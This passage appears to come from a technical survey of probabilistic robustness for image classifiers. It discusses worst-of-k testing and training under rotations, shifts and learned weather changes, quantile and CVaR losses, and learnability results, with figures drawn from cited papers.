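which is an unbiased estimate of $(1-p)^k$. Averaging it over the inputs gives the accuracy for every $k$ up to $n$. Even $k=2$ is informative, because the accuracy at $k=2$ minus the square of the accuracy at $k=1$ equals the variance of $p$ across inputs. That variance is zero for A and 0.0099 for B.

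### Small rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, applied the test to changes that could easily happen without an attacker. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels filled the empty corners. An angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift describe each change completely.

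They chose the angle and shifts in four ways. The first was a single random draw, and the second was the worst of ten. The third, a grid search, tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The fourth, a gradient attack, started from a random change and took 200 steps to increase the loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
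|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random change | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient attack | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The failure probabilities must vary widely between images. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% failure probability, ten draws would leave an accuracy of $0.6093^{10}$, or 0.7%, but the measured accuracy was 20.13%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1.0%, and the measured accuracy was 47.83%. Part of the reason on ImageNet is that the network mislabels 24% of the images without any change. Many of those images probably have a $p$ close to 1, so they account for much of the average failure rate, but each counts as only one failure regardless of the number of draws. Engstrom and colleagues also counted the harmful grid points for each image. Most images had few, while a significant minority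 failed on a fifth of the grid or more.

The gap between the last two rows consists of images that usually pass ten random draws but fail somewhere on the grid. They make up about 17% of the CIFAR-10 images and 16% of the ImageNet images. An image with a $p$ of 5% passes all ten draws 60% of the time, so a worst-of-10 test misses many images that fail this rarely.

The grid isn't exhaustive either. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, repeated the search with 7,500 combinations, and one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28%. They considered the difference small enough to keep the coarser grid.

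### Why the gradient attack did badly

On both data sets in the table, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single random draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images and found many peaks, most of them low, where the gradient attack gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so it may misclassify an image at two angles and classify it correctly at all those in between.

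This is the opposite of what Mądry and colleagues found for pixel changes, where attacks from different starting points ended at similar losses. The number of dimensions probably matters. An attack that reaches a low peak in the loss has few directions to leave it when there are only three parameters, but with thousands of pixels, it is more likely that at least one direction still increases the loss.

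The gradient attack did work on at least one network, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against pixel changes. It lowered accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 58.33% under one random change, but the worst of ten random changes lowered it further, to 19.38%.

The choice of $k$ can also affect how that network compares with an ordinary one. Their scores were nearly the same in the worst-of-10 test, at 19.38% for that network and 20.13% for the ordinary one, but under grid search that network scored higher, at 6.02% against 2.80%. Both grid-search scores are very low, so adversarial training on pixels gave little protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it lowered the grid-search score to 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network.

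A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests a system that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from camera images. It rolls the camera by angles up to a set limit, which it raises from 2 degrees to 30. A gradient attack did no better than random search, even though the roll angle was the only parameter to choose. A global search, which divides the range of angles systematically, found worse cases than either at every limit. With enough tries, random search would find any failure that covers a fair share of a one-dimensional range, so the failures it missed were probably confined to narrow ranges of angles, or it made too few tries.

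Averages over images can hide failures of this kind in newer models. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP are networks that turn images into lists of numbers, called features, for other models to use. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) finds that these features stay similar under rotations of up to 30 degrees. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) applies eleven fixed changes to images and finds that rotation, shifting and mirroring reduce CLIP's accuracy little or not at all. Neither result gives the share of images that fail under at least one change. If each of eleven changes broke a different 5% of the images, accuracy would be 95% under every change, but 55% of the images would fail at least once.

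### Three parameters and three thousand

The linear model explains why trying ten random perturbations tests robustness to rotations well but robustness to pixel noise hardly at all. It gives the distance that the best of $k$ random perturbations moves an input towards the boundary, as a fraction of the distance an attacker achieves with a perturbation of the same length. In three dimensions, the movement from one random perturbation is uniformly distributed between the attacker's full distance towards the boundary and the same distance away from it, so the best of $k$ tries averages $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of that distance.

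In 3,072 dimensions, a typical random perturbation achieves only 1.8% of the worst-case effect. The largest effect among $k$ random perturbations grows very slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k}$, a standard result for normal draws that Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) use in *MaxUp*.

| Random tries | Share of the attacker's distance, 3 dimensions | Share, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2.8% |
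| 100 | 98% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 8.8% |

The scattered angles show that real networks do not respond to rotations this smoothly. But random tries can still find an isolated bad region if it is large enough. If the region covers half the range of each of three parameters, a random try has a one in eight chance of landing in it, and at least one of ten tries does so 74% of the time. With 3,072 pixel values instead of three parameters, the chance for a single try falls to about $10^{-925}$.

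The quantile accuracies that *Probabilistically Robust Learning* reports for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network imply that the worst of ten random pixel perturbations would leave its accuracy at 75% or more, while PGD lowers it to 1.25%. For rotations and shifts, however, the worst of ten random tries caused most of the accuracy drop that grid search caused in a CIFAR-10 network.

### Training on the worst of ten

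The same procedure can supply training data. Engstrom and colleagues applied ten random combinations of rotation and shift to each training image and updated the network on the version with the highest loss. This took ten forward passes and one backward pass per image, instead of one of each, and made training about six times slower. They compared it with ordinary augmentation, which trains on one randomly changed version of each image.

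| Training and data set | No change | One random change | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random change, CIFAR-10 | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| Worst of 10, CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| One random change, ImageNet | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst of 10, ImageNet | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under random changes rose by only 1.4 percentage points, while accuracy under grid search rose by more than ten, so a test that used only random changes would miss most of the benefit. On ImageNet, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and barely improved on the ordinary network's 31.42% under grid search. Training on the worst of ten random changes did not lower clean accuracy. This difference in clean accuracy is hard to explain by the kind of images used, since both methods trained on unchanged images only by chance.

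Engstrom and colleagues added a vote at test time, in which the system applies several small random rotations and shifts to the incoming image and returns the most common label. This helps when the network is usually right near a harmful change, because most of the randomly changed images are then classified correctly. Together with training on the worst of ten, voting raised accuracy under grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, however, voting reduced clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%, because the added changes caused errors.

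### A penalty for changing the answer

Yang and colleagues kept the worst-of-ten search and added a second term to the loss. If $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes and $x'$ is the changed image, one version of their training loss is

$$\ell(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards the right label on the changed image. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any difference between the two outputs, whether or not the label is right. The search picks the change that moves the output furthest. The CIFAR-10 accuracies under grid search, with the same rotations and shifts as before, were as follows.

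| Choice of training change | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.29% | 73.22% |
| Worst of 10 | 71.17% | 77.47% |

Using the penalty with one random draw worked better than using the worst of ten draws without it, and took much less computation. With the penalty, searching among ten draws added only about four points. In a slightly different version of the method, going from ten draws to twenty raised accuracy from 77.34% to 77.52%, and Yang and colleagues estimate that training took about three times as long.

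They chose $\lambda$ based on accuracy under grid search on the test images, which somewhat favours the methods with a penalty. This advantage is unlikely to explain gains of six to fifteen points, especially since the penalty helped over a wide range of $\lambda$.

Gradient search was again a poor attack. One network scored 89.87% against it but only 69.74% against the grid. It still worked well for generating training images, and combined with a penalty it produced the best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, at 78.93%. A search too weak for testing can therefore be good enough for training, perhaps because training only needs changes that are consistently harder than average.

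On CIFAR-10, the penalty using the worst of ten random changes lowered clean accuracy from 91.76% to 90.41%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 95.48% with ordinary training to 96.13%. Yang and colleagues prove that if data is unlimited and the changes never alter the correct label, the most robust classifier is also the most accurate on unchanged images. House numbers in photographs are already tilted to varying degrees, so learning to ignore small rotations also helps on the ordinary test set.

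### Worst-of-k as a training aid

*MaxUp* uses the method mainly to raise clean accuracy. Gong and colleagues create several randomly altered copies of each training image and train on the copy with the highest loss. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they show what this adds to the ordinary loss. Each copy raises or lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the gradient. In an average over copies, the rises and falls cancel out. Picking the highest loss keeps the rises, so the expected training loss is approximately

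$$\ell+c\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2,$$

where $c$ is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\log k}$. Training on the worst copy therefore discourages steep changes in the loss around each image.

*MaxUp* produced small but consistent gains in clean accuracy. With four copies per image and CutMix, which pastes patches of one photograph into another, it raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 78.6% to 78.9%, and that of a larger network from 85.57% to 85.80%. On CIFAR-100, where the copies had random squares cut out, four copies raised one network's accuracy from 73.64% to 75.26%, but 20 copies raised it only to 74.37%, so searching more copies was not always better. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) extends the idea to networks that learn new tasks from a few examples, by training them on the hardest of several altered versions of a whole task.

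*MaxUp* also did well on a test of worst-case robustness, even though it only draws random noise. The test uses a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that a network gives most often to noisy copies of an image. The more often the right label wins, the further an attacker has to move the image to change the result, and this distance is guaranteed with high probability. With *MaxUp*, Gong and colleagues certified 17% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of Euclidean length 2.5, compared with 6% for plain training on noise and 14% for training on PGD attacks. At length 0.25, *MaxUp* and the PGD method were equal at 74%. Random tries help here because the smoothed classifier's guarantee against chosen perturbations depends on how often the network is right under random noise.

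### Learned snow and haze

No simple formula turns a photograph of a sunny street into a snowy one, so *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) trains a separate network to do it, using unlabelled sunny and snowy photographs that need not show the same scenes. The network takes an image and a short list of numbers, two for small images and eight for larger ones, that control properties such as the amount of snow. Because the list is so short, random search is practical again. The method draws $k$ random lists, keeps those with the highest loss, and trains on the altered images together with the originals.

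One experiment used photographs of traffic signs with five levels of bad conditions. The image-altering network learned from unlabelled photographs at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier was trained with $k=10$ on labelled clean photographs. The competing methods also used labelled photographs from level 2. The table shows accuracies at level 5, the most severe.

| Condition | Ordinary training | PGD training | Worst of 10 learned changes |
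|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of color | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

These gains could come from the realistic changes or from picking the worst of them. Another experiment in the paper helps separate the two by also training on all the random draws. Across seven shifts in brightness, contrast and weather, training on the worst draws was on average 20 points better than ordinary training, but less than one point better than training on all the draws, and it did worse than the latter on two of the seven. The paper's largest gains on ImageNet photographs with artificial snow, fog and similar corruptions, up to almost 30 points, come from training on all the draws.

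Picking the worst may have added so little because the printed algorithm picks once for the whole training batch rather than separately for each image. It draws one list of numbers for each image, adds up the losses over the batch, repeats this $k$ times, and keeps the round with the highest total. In a large batch, lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel, so the average loss differs little between rounds. With 64 images whose losses vary independently and equally, picking the worst round would raise the average loss by only an eighth as much as picking the worst draw for each image.

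Raising $k$ from 1 to 20 improved accuracy on one brightness shift from 81.2% to 83.2%, and $k=50$ gave 82.5%. Robey and colleagues also tried gradient search over the same numbers. It did far worse than random draws on both SVHN shifts, with 52.2% against 70.9% for brightness, but better on some others, including the brightness of German traffic signs, with 64.8% against 50.4%. All these scores are ordinary accuracies on images from the new conditions, so they measure whether worst-of-$k$ training helps under distribution shift, not how many images would be classified correctly under every one of $k$ different snowfalls.

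## Does relaxing the worst case remove its cost in accuracy and data?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues got 94.38% with ordinary training and 84.38% with training on PGD attacks. Certified training, which builds a proof of robustness into the training process, tends to lower clean accuracy more. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) cites a drop of 35%.

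For some sets of classifiers, finding a good one also takes far more examples under the worst-case loss than under the ordinary loss, and some standard methods never find one. Robey and colleagues argue that tolerating a small fraction $\rho$ of failures removes both the loss of accuracy and the need for extra data. They prove this for particular problems, but the result about data does not hold in general.

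### Two Gaussian classes

The accuracy result assumes two classes of inputs in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each normally distributed around its centre with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which must be smaller than $\|\mu\|$, the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them.

A linear classifier meets the tolerance at an input if the input is on the correct side of the boundary and at least $v_\rho$ away from it. Here $v_\rho$ is the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that slices off a fraction $\rho$ of its volume. Requiring this margin raises the error rate exactly as much as moving every input $v_\rho$ closer to the boundary. The best linear classifier for tolerance $\rho$ is therefore the best ordinary classifier for two classes whose centres have each moved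 $v_\rho$ towards the other:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\!\left(x\cdot\mu\Big(1-\frac{v_\rho}{\|\mu\|}\Big)-\frac q2\right),\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs in the class centred at $\mu$. At $\rho=\tfrac12$ the distance $v_\rho$ is zero, which gives the best ordinary classifier. At $\rho=0$ it is $\varepsilon$, which gives the best worst-case classifier. For a fixed tolerance in between, $v_\rho$ is about $\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)/\sqrt d$, the same distance as in the linear model of random noise.

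If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible clean error is $\Phi(-\|\mu\|)$, and the share of inputs that fail at tolerance $\rho$ is $\Phi(-\|\mu\|+v_\rho)$. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for every positive $\rho$ but stays constant at $\rho=0$. With $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the clean error is 2.3% and the formula gives these failure rates:

| Dimensions | $\rho=1\%$ | $\rho=$ one in a million | $\rho=0$ |
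|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8% | 6.0% | 15.9% |
| 3,072 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| 150,528 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the gap in squared error also shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for positive tolerances.

The table compares a failure rate under perturbation with a clean error rate, so the gap between them is not a loss of clean accuracy. When the classes are equally common, $q$ is zero and the formula gives the same classifier at every tolerance. The best worst-case classifier then already has the best possible clean accuracy, and allowing a tolerance cannot improve it.

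Worst-case robustness does reduce clean accuracy when one class is rarer. If the class centred at $\mu$ makes up 10% of inputs, the best ordinary classifier has a clean error of 1.2% and misses 7.3% of the rare class, while the worst-case classifier has a clean error of 1.9% and misses 18.4%. Relaxing the requirement to a tolerance of 1% in 3,072 dimensions brings the clean error back to 1.2%, so in this example it removes the loss of accuracy.

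### A vanishing trade-off or a vanishing requirement?

Robey and colleagues describe a phase transition at $\rho=0$. For any positive tolerance $\rho$, the gap vanishes in high dimensions, even though the classifier withstands all but a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations.

The same formula supports a less favourable reading. In the linear model, tolerating some harmful perturbations is equivalent to requiring full protection within a smaller radius, $v_\rho$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. The penalty in accuracy and data disappears because the requirement becomes nearly trivial as $d$ grows. The more favourable reading is fair if perturbations are random, since at least 99% of them do no harm, but the classifier has gained almost no protection against perturbations that somebody chooses.

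The phase transition also depends on holding the tolerance $\rho$ fixed while $d$ grows. In any fixed dimension, $v_\rho$ rises smoothly from zero to $\varepsilon$ as $\rho$ shrinks to zero. To keep $v_\rho$ at half of $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ would have to shrink exponentially with $d$, and the gap would then stay constant.

The result also assumes that $\varepsilon$ and $\|\mu\|$ stay fixed as $d$ grows. Under a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the maximum perturbation length grows as $\sqrt d$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt d$ in $v_\rho$. Whether the gap still shrinks depends on how quickly the classes move apart as pixels are added.

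The gap between clean and quantile accuracy is not negligible in real networks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose inputs have 3,072 dimensions, had 94.38% clean accuracy but 79.17% quantile accuracy at a tolerance of 1%, a gap of about 15 points. In the Gaussian model with equal classes, this gap would be tiny, and ordinary training would already give the best classifier for every tolerance.

### A class that needs fewer examples

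The result about data uses some learning theory, in which a hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that a training method may choose from, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class is learnable from a finite number of examples, whatever the data distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

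The relevant measure of complexity under the worst-case loss is the largest number of inputs that the class can split in every possible way into robust and non-robust ones. This number can be far larger than the class's VC dimension.

Robey and colleagues construct an example for any chosen tolerance $\rho_o$ below one half. For $\rho_o=1\%$, the example can use eight images so far apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. The class has one classifier for each of the 256 subsets of these images, and each classifier errs only in a tiny region near each image in its subset. No two classifiers share a region. Under the worst-case loss, one tiny region is enough to make an image fail, so the 256 classifiers produce all 256 patterns of failure. The relevant dimension is therefore 8, although the ordinary VC dimension of the class is 1. At any tolerance from 1% to 99%, the regions are too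 small to make an image fail, and learning is as easy as in the ordinary case.

The number of images in this construction is $\log_2(1/\rho_o)$, rounded up, plus one. That makes 21 for a tolerance of one in a million. (Smaller regions would leave room for more images, so the advantage could be made larger.)

This is weaker support than it seems. At the tolerances where learning is easy, all the classifiers have the same quantile loss on every input, so a learner needs few examples because any of them will do equally well. Robey and colleagues also build the class for the chosen $\rho_o$, and at a stricter tolerance the tiny regions may count again. The proposition shows only that there are classes for which probabilistically robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, though they state this more broadly in their introduction.

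### A class that proper learners cannot learn

The claim is false for some hypothesis classes. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) studies proper learning, in which the learner must return a member of the hypothesis class. Training a network is normally proper, because it chooses weights for a fixed architecture. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that some classes with finite VC dimension can be learned under the worst-case loss only by improper methods, which may return a classifier outside the class. This result rules out only proper learning, although Robey and colleagues cite it as showing that worst-case learning can be impossible.

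Raman and colleagues prove the same for the quantile loss. For every tolerance $\rho$ below 100%, they construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper method can learn, even when the perturbations come uniformly from a ball.

Their construction also gives each classifier its own tiny error regions, but adds a larger region around each image in which every classifier errs. This shared region has probability exactly $\rho$, the full tolerance, so any additional tiny region puts the image over the limit. The shared region doesn't raise the VC dimension, because all the classifiers give the same label there.

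To see why proper learning fails, suppose there are 300 images, all with the correct label 1, and the class contains only the classifiers that fail on exactly 100 of them. The data come from 200 of the images, but the learner doesn't know which. One classifier fails only on the other 100, so it is perfect on the data. The learner sees 100 examples, and can at best pick a classifier whose 100 failures are all among the 200 images it hasn't seen. On average, half of those failures are on images the data come from, so the expected error is at least 25%. The same argument works with any number of images, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

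An improper learner could succeed here by returning the classifier that always outputs 1, which is outside the class but correct on all 300 images under every perturbation.

These examples require infinitely many possible perturbations. If there are only $K$, Raman and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough for proper learning, with a number of examples that grows as $\ln K$. A CIFAR-10 image under a limit of 8/255 has at most $17^{3072}$ digital perturbations, so $\ln K$ is at most about 8,700. Learning is possible in principle, but the guarantee may require thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning. The same logarithm applies to the worst-case loss, so this bound shows no advantage for the quantile.

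### Losses without a jump

The construction works because the quantile loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the tolerance, so an arbitrarily small region can decide the result. Raman and colleagues show that the problem goes away if the loss changes gradually with the local failure probability $p$. Any class with a finite VC dimension is then properly learnable, simply by choosing the member with the lowest average loss on the training data. One such loss is the CVaR of a 0-or-1 loss, $\min\{p/\rho,1\}$. (The theorem doesn't directly cover the CVaR of cross-entropy, which Robey and colleagues use in training.)

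The number of examples this guarantee requires grows with the square of the loss's steepness, apart from a logarithmic factor. At $\rho=1\%$ the loss is 100 times as steep as it is for average-case robustness, so the bound is about 10,000 times as large. At $\rho=10^{-6}$ the bound is about a trillion times as large. These are upper limits, so learning may take far fewer examples, but the guarantee becomes less useful in practice as the loss approaches the worst case.

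A gradual loss can also make learning easy by leaving almost nothing to learn. Raman and colleagues give the example of classifiers that label a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$, for any $\omega$. This class has infinite VC dimension. But if a perturbation multiplies $x$ by a random number between −1 and 1, positive and negative signs are equally likely for any nonzero $x$ and $\omega$, so nearly all these classifiers have a failure probability of one half.

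Learning can also become possible if the result is judged by a milder standard than the one used in training. For example, a learner could minimise the quantile loss at a tolerance of 1% on its training data and then be tested at 2%. With enough examples, its failure rate at 2% will be at most slightly higher than the best rate that any member of the class achieves at 1%. The proof uses a loss that rises gradually between 1% and 2%, the two points where the quantile losses jump.

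The same argument applies to adversarial training, provided it finds the true maximum loss. Given enough examples, the classifier's failure rate at any positive tolerance will be at most slightly above the lowest worst-case error in the class. This holds for any perturbation distribution the tester chooses, which is useful when nobody knows the right one. But the lowest worst-case error may itself be high, which would make the guarantee weak.

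The slack can come from a smaller perturbation set instead of a probability. Raman and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that trains on the full set but faces a worst-case test on the smaller one. The result requires that every error in the smaller set lies inside or adjoins a small ball of errors.

### A wrong label with zero loss

In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues found a different problem with the quantile loss. The loss depends on the perturbed copies of an input, and under a continuous distribution the unperturbed input has zero probability. A classifier can therefore mislabel an input and still have zero loss, as long as it labels most of the nearby copies correctly. In their illustration, the region assigned to the wrong class has a thin spike that extends to the data point. The spike's volume is below the tolerance, so this classifier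 scores as well as one without the spike.

Something similar happens in real networks. Robey and colleagues trained a network to recognize house numbers, using images attacked with a single gradient step. Its accuracy was 80.69% on clean images and 85.55% under random perturbations. The network must therefore have misclassified at least 4.86% of the images when they were clean but classified them correctly under some perturbations.

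The corrected loss counts an input as a failure if its own label is wrong or if too many of its copies are:

$$\max\big\{\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y],\ \mathbf 1[p(x)>\rho]\big\}.$$

Averaged over the data, the corrected loss equals the clean error plus the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that have a failure probability above $\rho$. Only inputs near the decision boundary contribute to the second term, so it is a kind of perimeter. As the perturbations shrink, this term divided by their size approaches a weighted length of the boundary. Training on the corrected loss therefore amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries near the data.

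The correction also makes the relaxation approach ordinary training at its loosest. With $\min\{p/\rho,1\}$ in the penalty, $\rho$ can grow beyond 1, and the penalty then fades and leaves only the clean error. Without the correction, a large $\rho$ gives average-case robustness divided by a constant, which never matches ordinary training. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training in both versions.

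In another example from the paper, a tolerance removes a real conflict. Two images from different classes are so close that their perturbation sets overlap. Under the worst-case loss, a classifier must fail on at least one of them, because it can't give the overlap both labels. If the tolerance is 0.9 times the overlap's share of each set, any classifier that splits the overlap roughly in half and labels the rest correctly has zero quantile loss on both images.

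The boundary inside the overlap can have any shape, including arbitrarily thin stripes, so the quantile loss does not favor simple boundaries. As the stripes get thinner, the classifiers converge to a uniform mixture of the two labels, which is not itself a classifier. This is one reason the existence proofs for optimal classifiers don't extend to the hard threshold.

### Limits from overlapping classes

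Some errors are unavoidable even with unlimited data, because identical inputs can belong to different classes. The lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error, and in the Gaussian example it is the 2.3% clean error. The Bayes error also matters for photographs, since Zhang and Sun note that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined.

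Requiring nearby inputs to have the same label adds to this error wherever the classes are close together. Zhang and Sun show that the added error is smaller with a tolerance than in the worst case, so the highest achievable accuracy is greater. This maximum never falls as the tolerance loosens, because a classifier that passes at a 1% tolerance also passes at 2%. Training may not reach the maximum, though, and they point out that existing methods for probabilistic robustness still lose some accuracy.

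They also prove that an optimal classifier gives each input the label it gives most often to that input's neighbours. If a classifier breaks this rule at an input, most of its neighbours have a different label from it, so the input already fails the consistency test, and switching it to the most common label can't make the classifier worse. Following the rule doesn't make a classifier optimal, since a classifier that gives every input the same label also follows it.

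The rule also gives full protection against very small changes to an input. Moving an input slightly replaces only a few of its neighbours, so the most common label stays the same. For a ball in 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, their bound on this change guarantees the same label within about $0.024\,\varepsilon$ of every input that passes, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, this distance increases to $0.042\,\varepsilon$.

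## How can a network be trained on the tail of the perturbation distribution?

Training a network on an intermediate measure means applying the rule $\mathcal{R}$ to the losses around each training input and choosing the weights that minimise the average result. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues call this risk-based training. In practice, the procedure draws a few perturbations of each image, computes their losses and uses the gradient of $\mathcal{R}$ to update the weights.

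By the chain rule, that gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients at the individual perturbations, so choosing a rule means choosing the weights. The table lists the weights for five random perturbations of one image.

| Rule | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% quantile | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
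| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| Tilted loss, $t=10$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10-norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |

(The zeros in the last two rows are rounded. The weights of a q-norm can add up to less than 100%.)

### Noise augmentation

When the training objective is the mean loss over perturbations, one random perturbation per image is enough, because the gradient of the loss on the perturbed image equals, on average, the gradient of the mean loss. Wang and colleagues add that training need not include the original images.

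Other rules need several draws per image. With only one draw, the CVaR, tilted loss and q-norm all equal that draw's loss, so training on any of them is the same as noise augmentation.

Noise augmentation seldom samples the perturbations that cause rare failures. If a network errs on one in 1,000 perturbations of an image, and training makes 115 passes through the data with one random perturbation of the image per pass, the chance of drawing at least one that causes an error is about 11%. Training gives such a draw no more weight than any other.

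### CVaR training

The table shows why the quantile is a poor training objective. Its gradient comes only from the perturbation at the quantile, so the two perturbations with higher losses have no influence, even though those are where the network most needs to improve. CVaR gives all the weight to those two.

Robey and colleagues also have a computational reason for using CVaR, since it can be written as

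$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\min_\alpha\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Raising the threshold $\alpha$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and decreases the second by $\Pr[\ell\ge\alpha]/\rho$ times as much. The two effects balance when a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed $\alpha$, so the best threshold is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the loss. Finding $\alpha$ is a convex problem for any network, while an attack has to maximize a loss with many local maxima.

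The algorithm processes each batch of images as follows.

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. For each image, find the share of these losses that are at or above its threshold $\alpha$.
3. Change $\alpha$ by a step size times (share$/\rho-1$). The threshold rises if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it and falls if fewer do.
4. Repeat the first three steps $T$ times, with new perturbations each time.
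5. Add up the amounts by which the latest losses exceed $\alpha$, and divide by $\rho M$. Average over the batch and compute the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Perturbations with losses below $\alpha$ contribute nothing.
6. Update the weights, and go on to the next batch.

Step 5 can treat $\alpha$ as a constant because, at the best threshold, a small change in $\alpha$ makes no difference to CVaR.

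Robey and colleagues used $M=20$ and a threshold step size of 1, and found little benefit from more than ten threshold steps. Taken literally, that step size is too large for small tolerances. Suppose $\rho=5\%$, the threshold $\alpha$ starts at zero, and all 20 losses lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do for an image the network handles well. In the first step all the losses exceed $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ jumps to 19. It then falls by 1 per step and is still at 10 after ten steps. No loss exceeds 10, so the image has no effect on the update to the network. A smaller step would avoid this, as would sorting the losses and reading off the threshold directly.

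### When the tail contains less than one draw

Neither remedy helps if $\rho M$ is below 1. With $\rho=1\%$ and $M=20$, an average of only 0.2 draws per image fall in the worst 1% of perturbations. Even if $\alpha$ is exactly right, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 losses exceeds it and the image contributes nothing to the update. Otherwise, usually one loss exceeds $\alpha$ and its gradient is multiplied by five, so the updates are correct on average but very noisy.

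Fitting $\alpha$ to the same 20 draws doesn't solve the problem, because the best threshold is then the highest of the 20 losses and CVaR equals that loss, as in worst-of-20 training. The effective tolerance is therefore about 5%, whatever value of $\rho$ the user sets. Training on the worst 1% takes at least 100 draws per image, and on the worst millionth, at least a million.

Robey and colleagues found that larger values of $\rho$ tended to give higher quantile accuracy, even at strict test tolerances. They call this perhaps surprising and suggest unstable training at small $\rho$ as a possible cause.

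The candidate values $\rho=2$, 3 and 4 are too large to be shares. Even when every loss exceeds the threshold $\alpha$, the share is only 1, which is less than $\rho$, so the algorithm keeps lowering $\alpha$. The losses of all 20 draws end up above it and get equal weight. The update is then the gradient of the mean loss divided by $\rho$, which is noise augmentation with 20 draws per image and a smaller step. (Weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero, is not divided by $\rho$, so it becomes relatively stronger.) Some of the networks that Robey and colleagues present as trained on the tail may therefore have been trained on the mean.

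### Tilted losses and q-norms

The gradient of the tilted loss weights each perturbation in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$. Robey and colleagues report that this gradient becomes unstable at large $t$ in deep networks. A likely reason is that small differences in loss become large differences in weight. If two draws have losses of 3.0 and 2.9, the first gets 1.1 times the weight of the second at $t=1$, but 148 times the weight at $t=50$. The network then learns almost entirely from the first draw, and a small change to the network can reverse which draw has the higher loss. The curvature of the tilted loss also contains a term proportional to $t$, so training needs smaller steps as $t$ grows.

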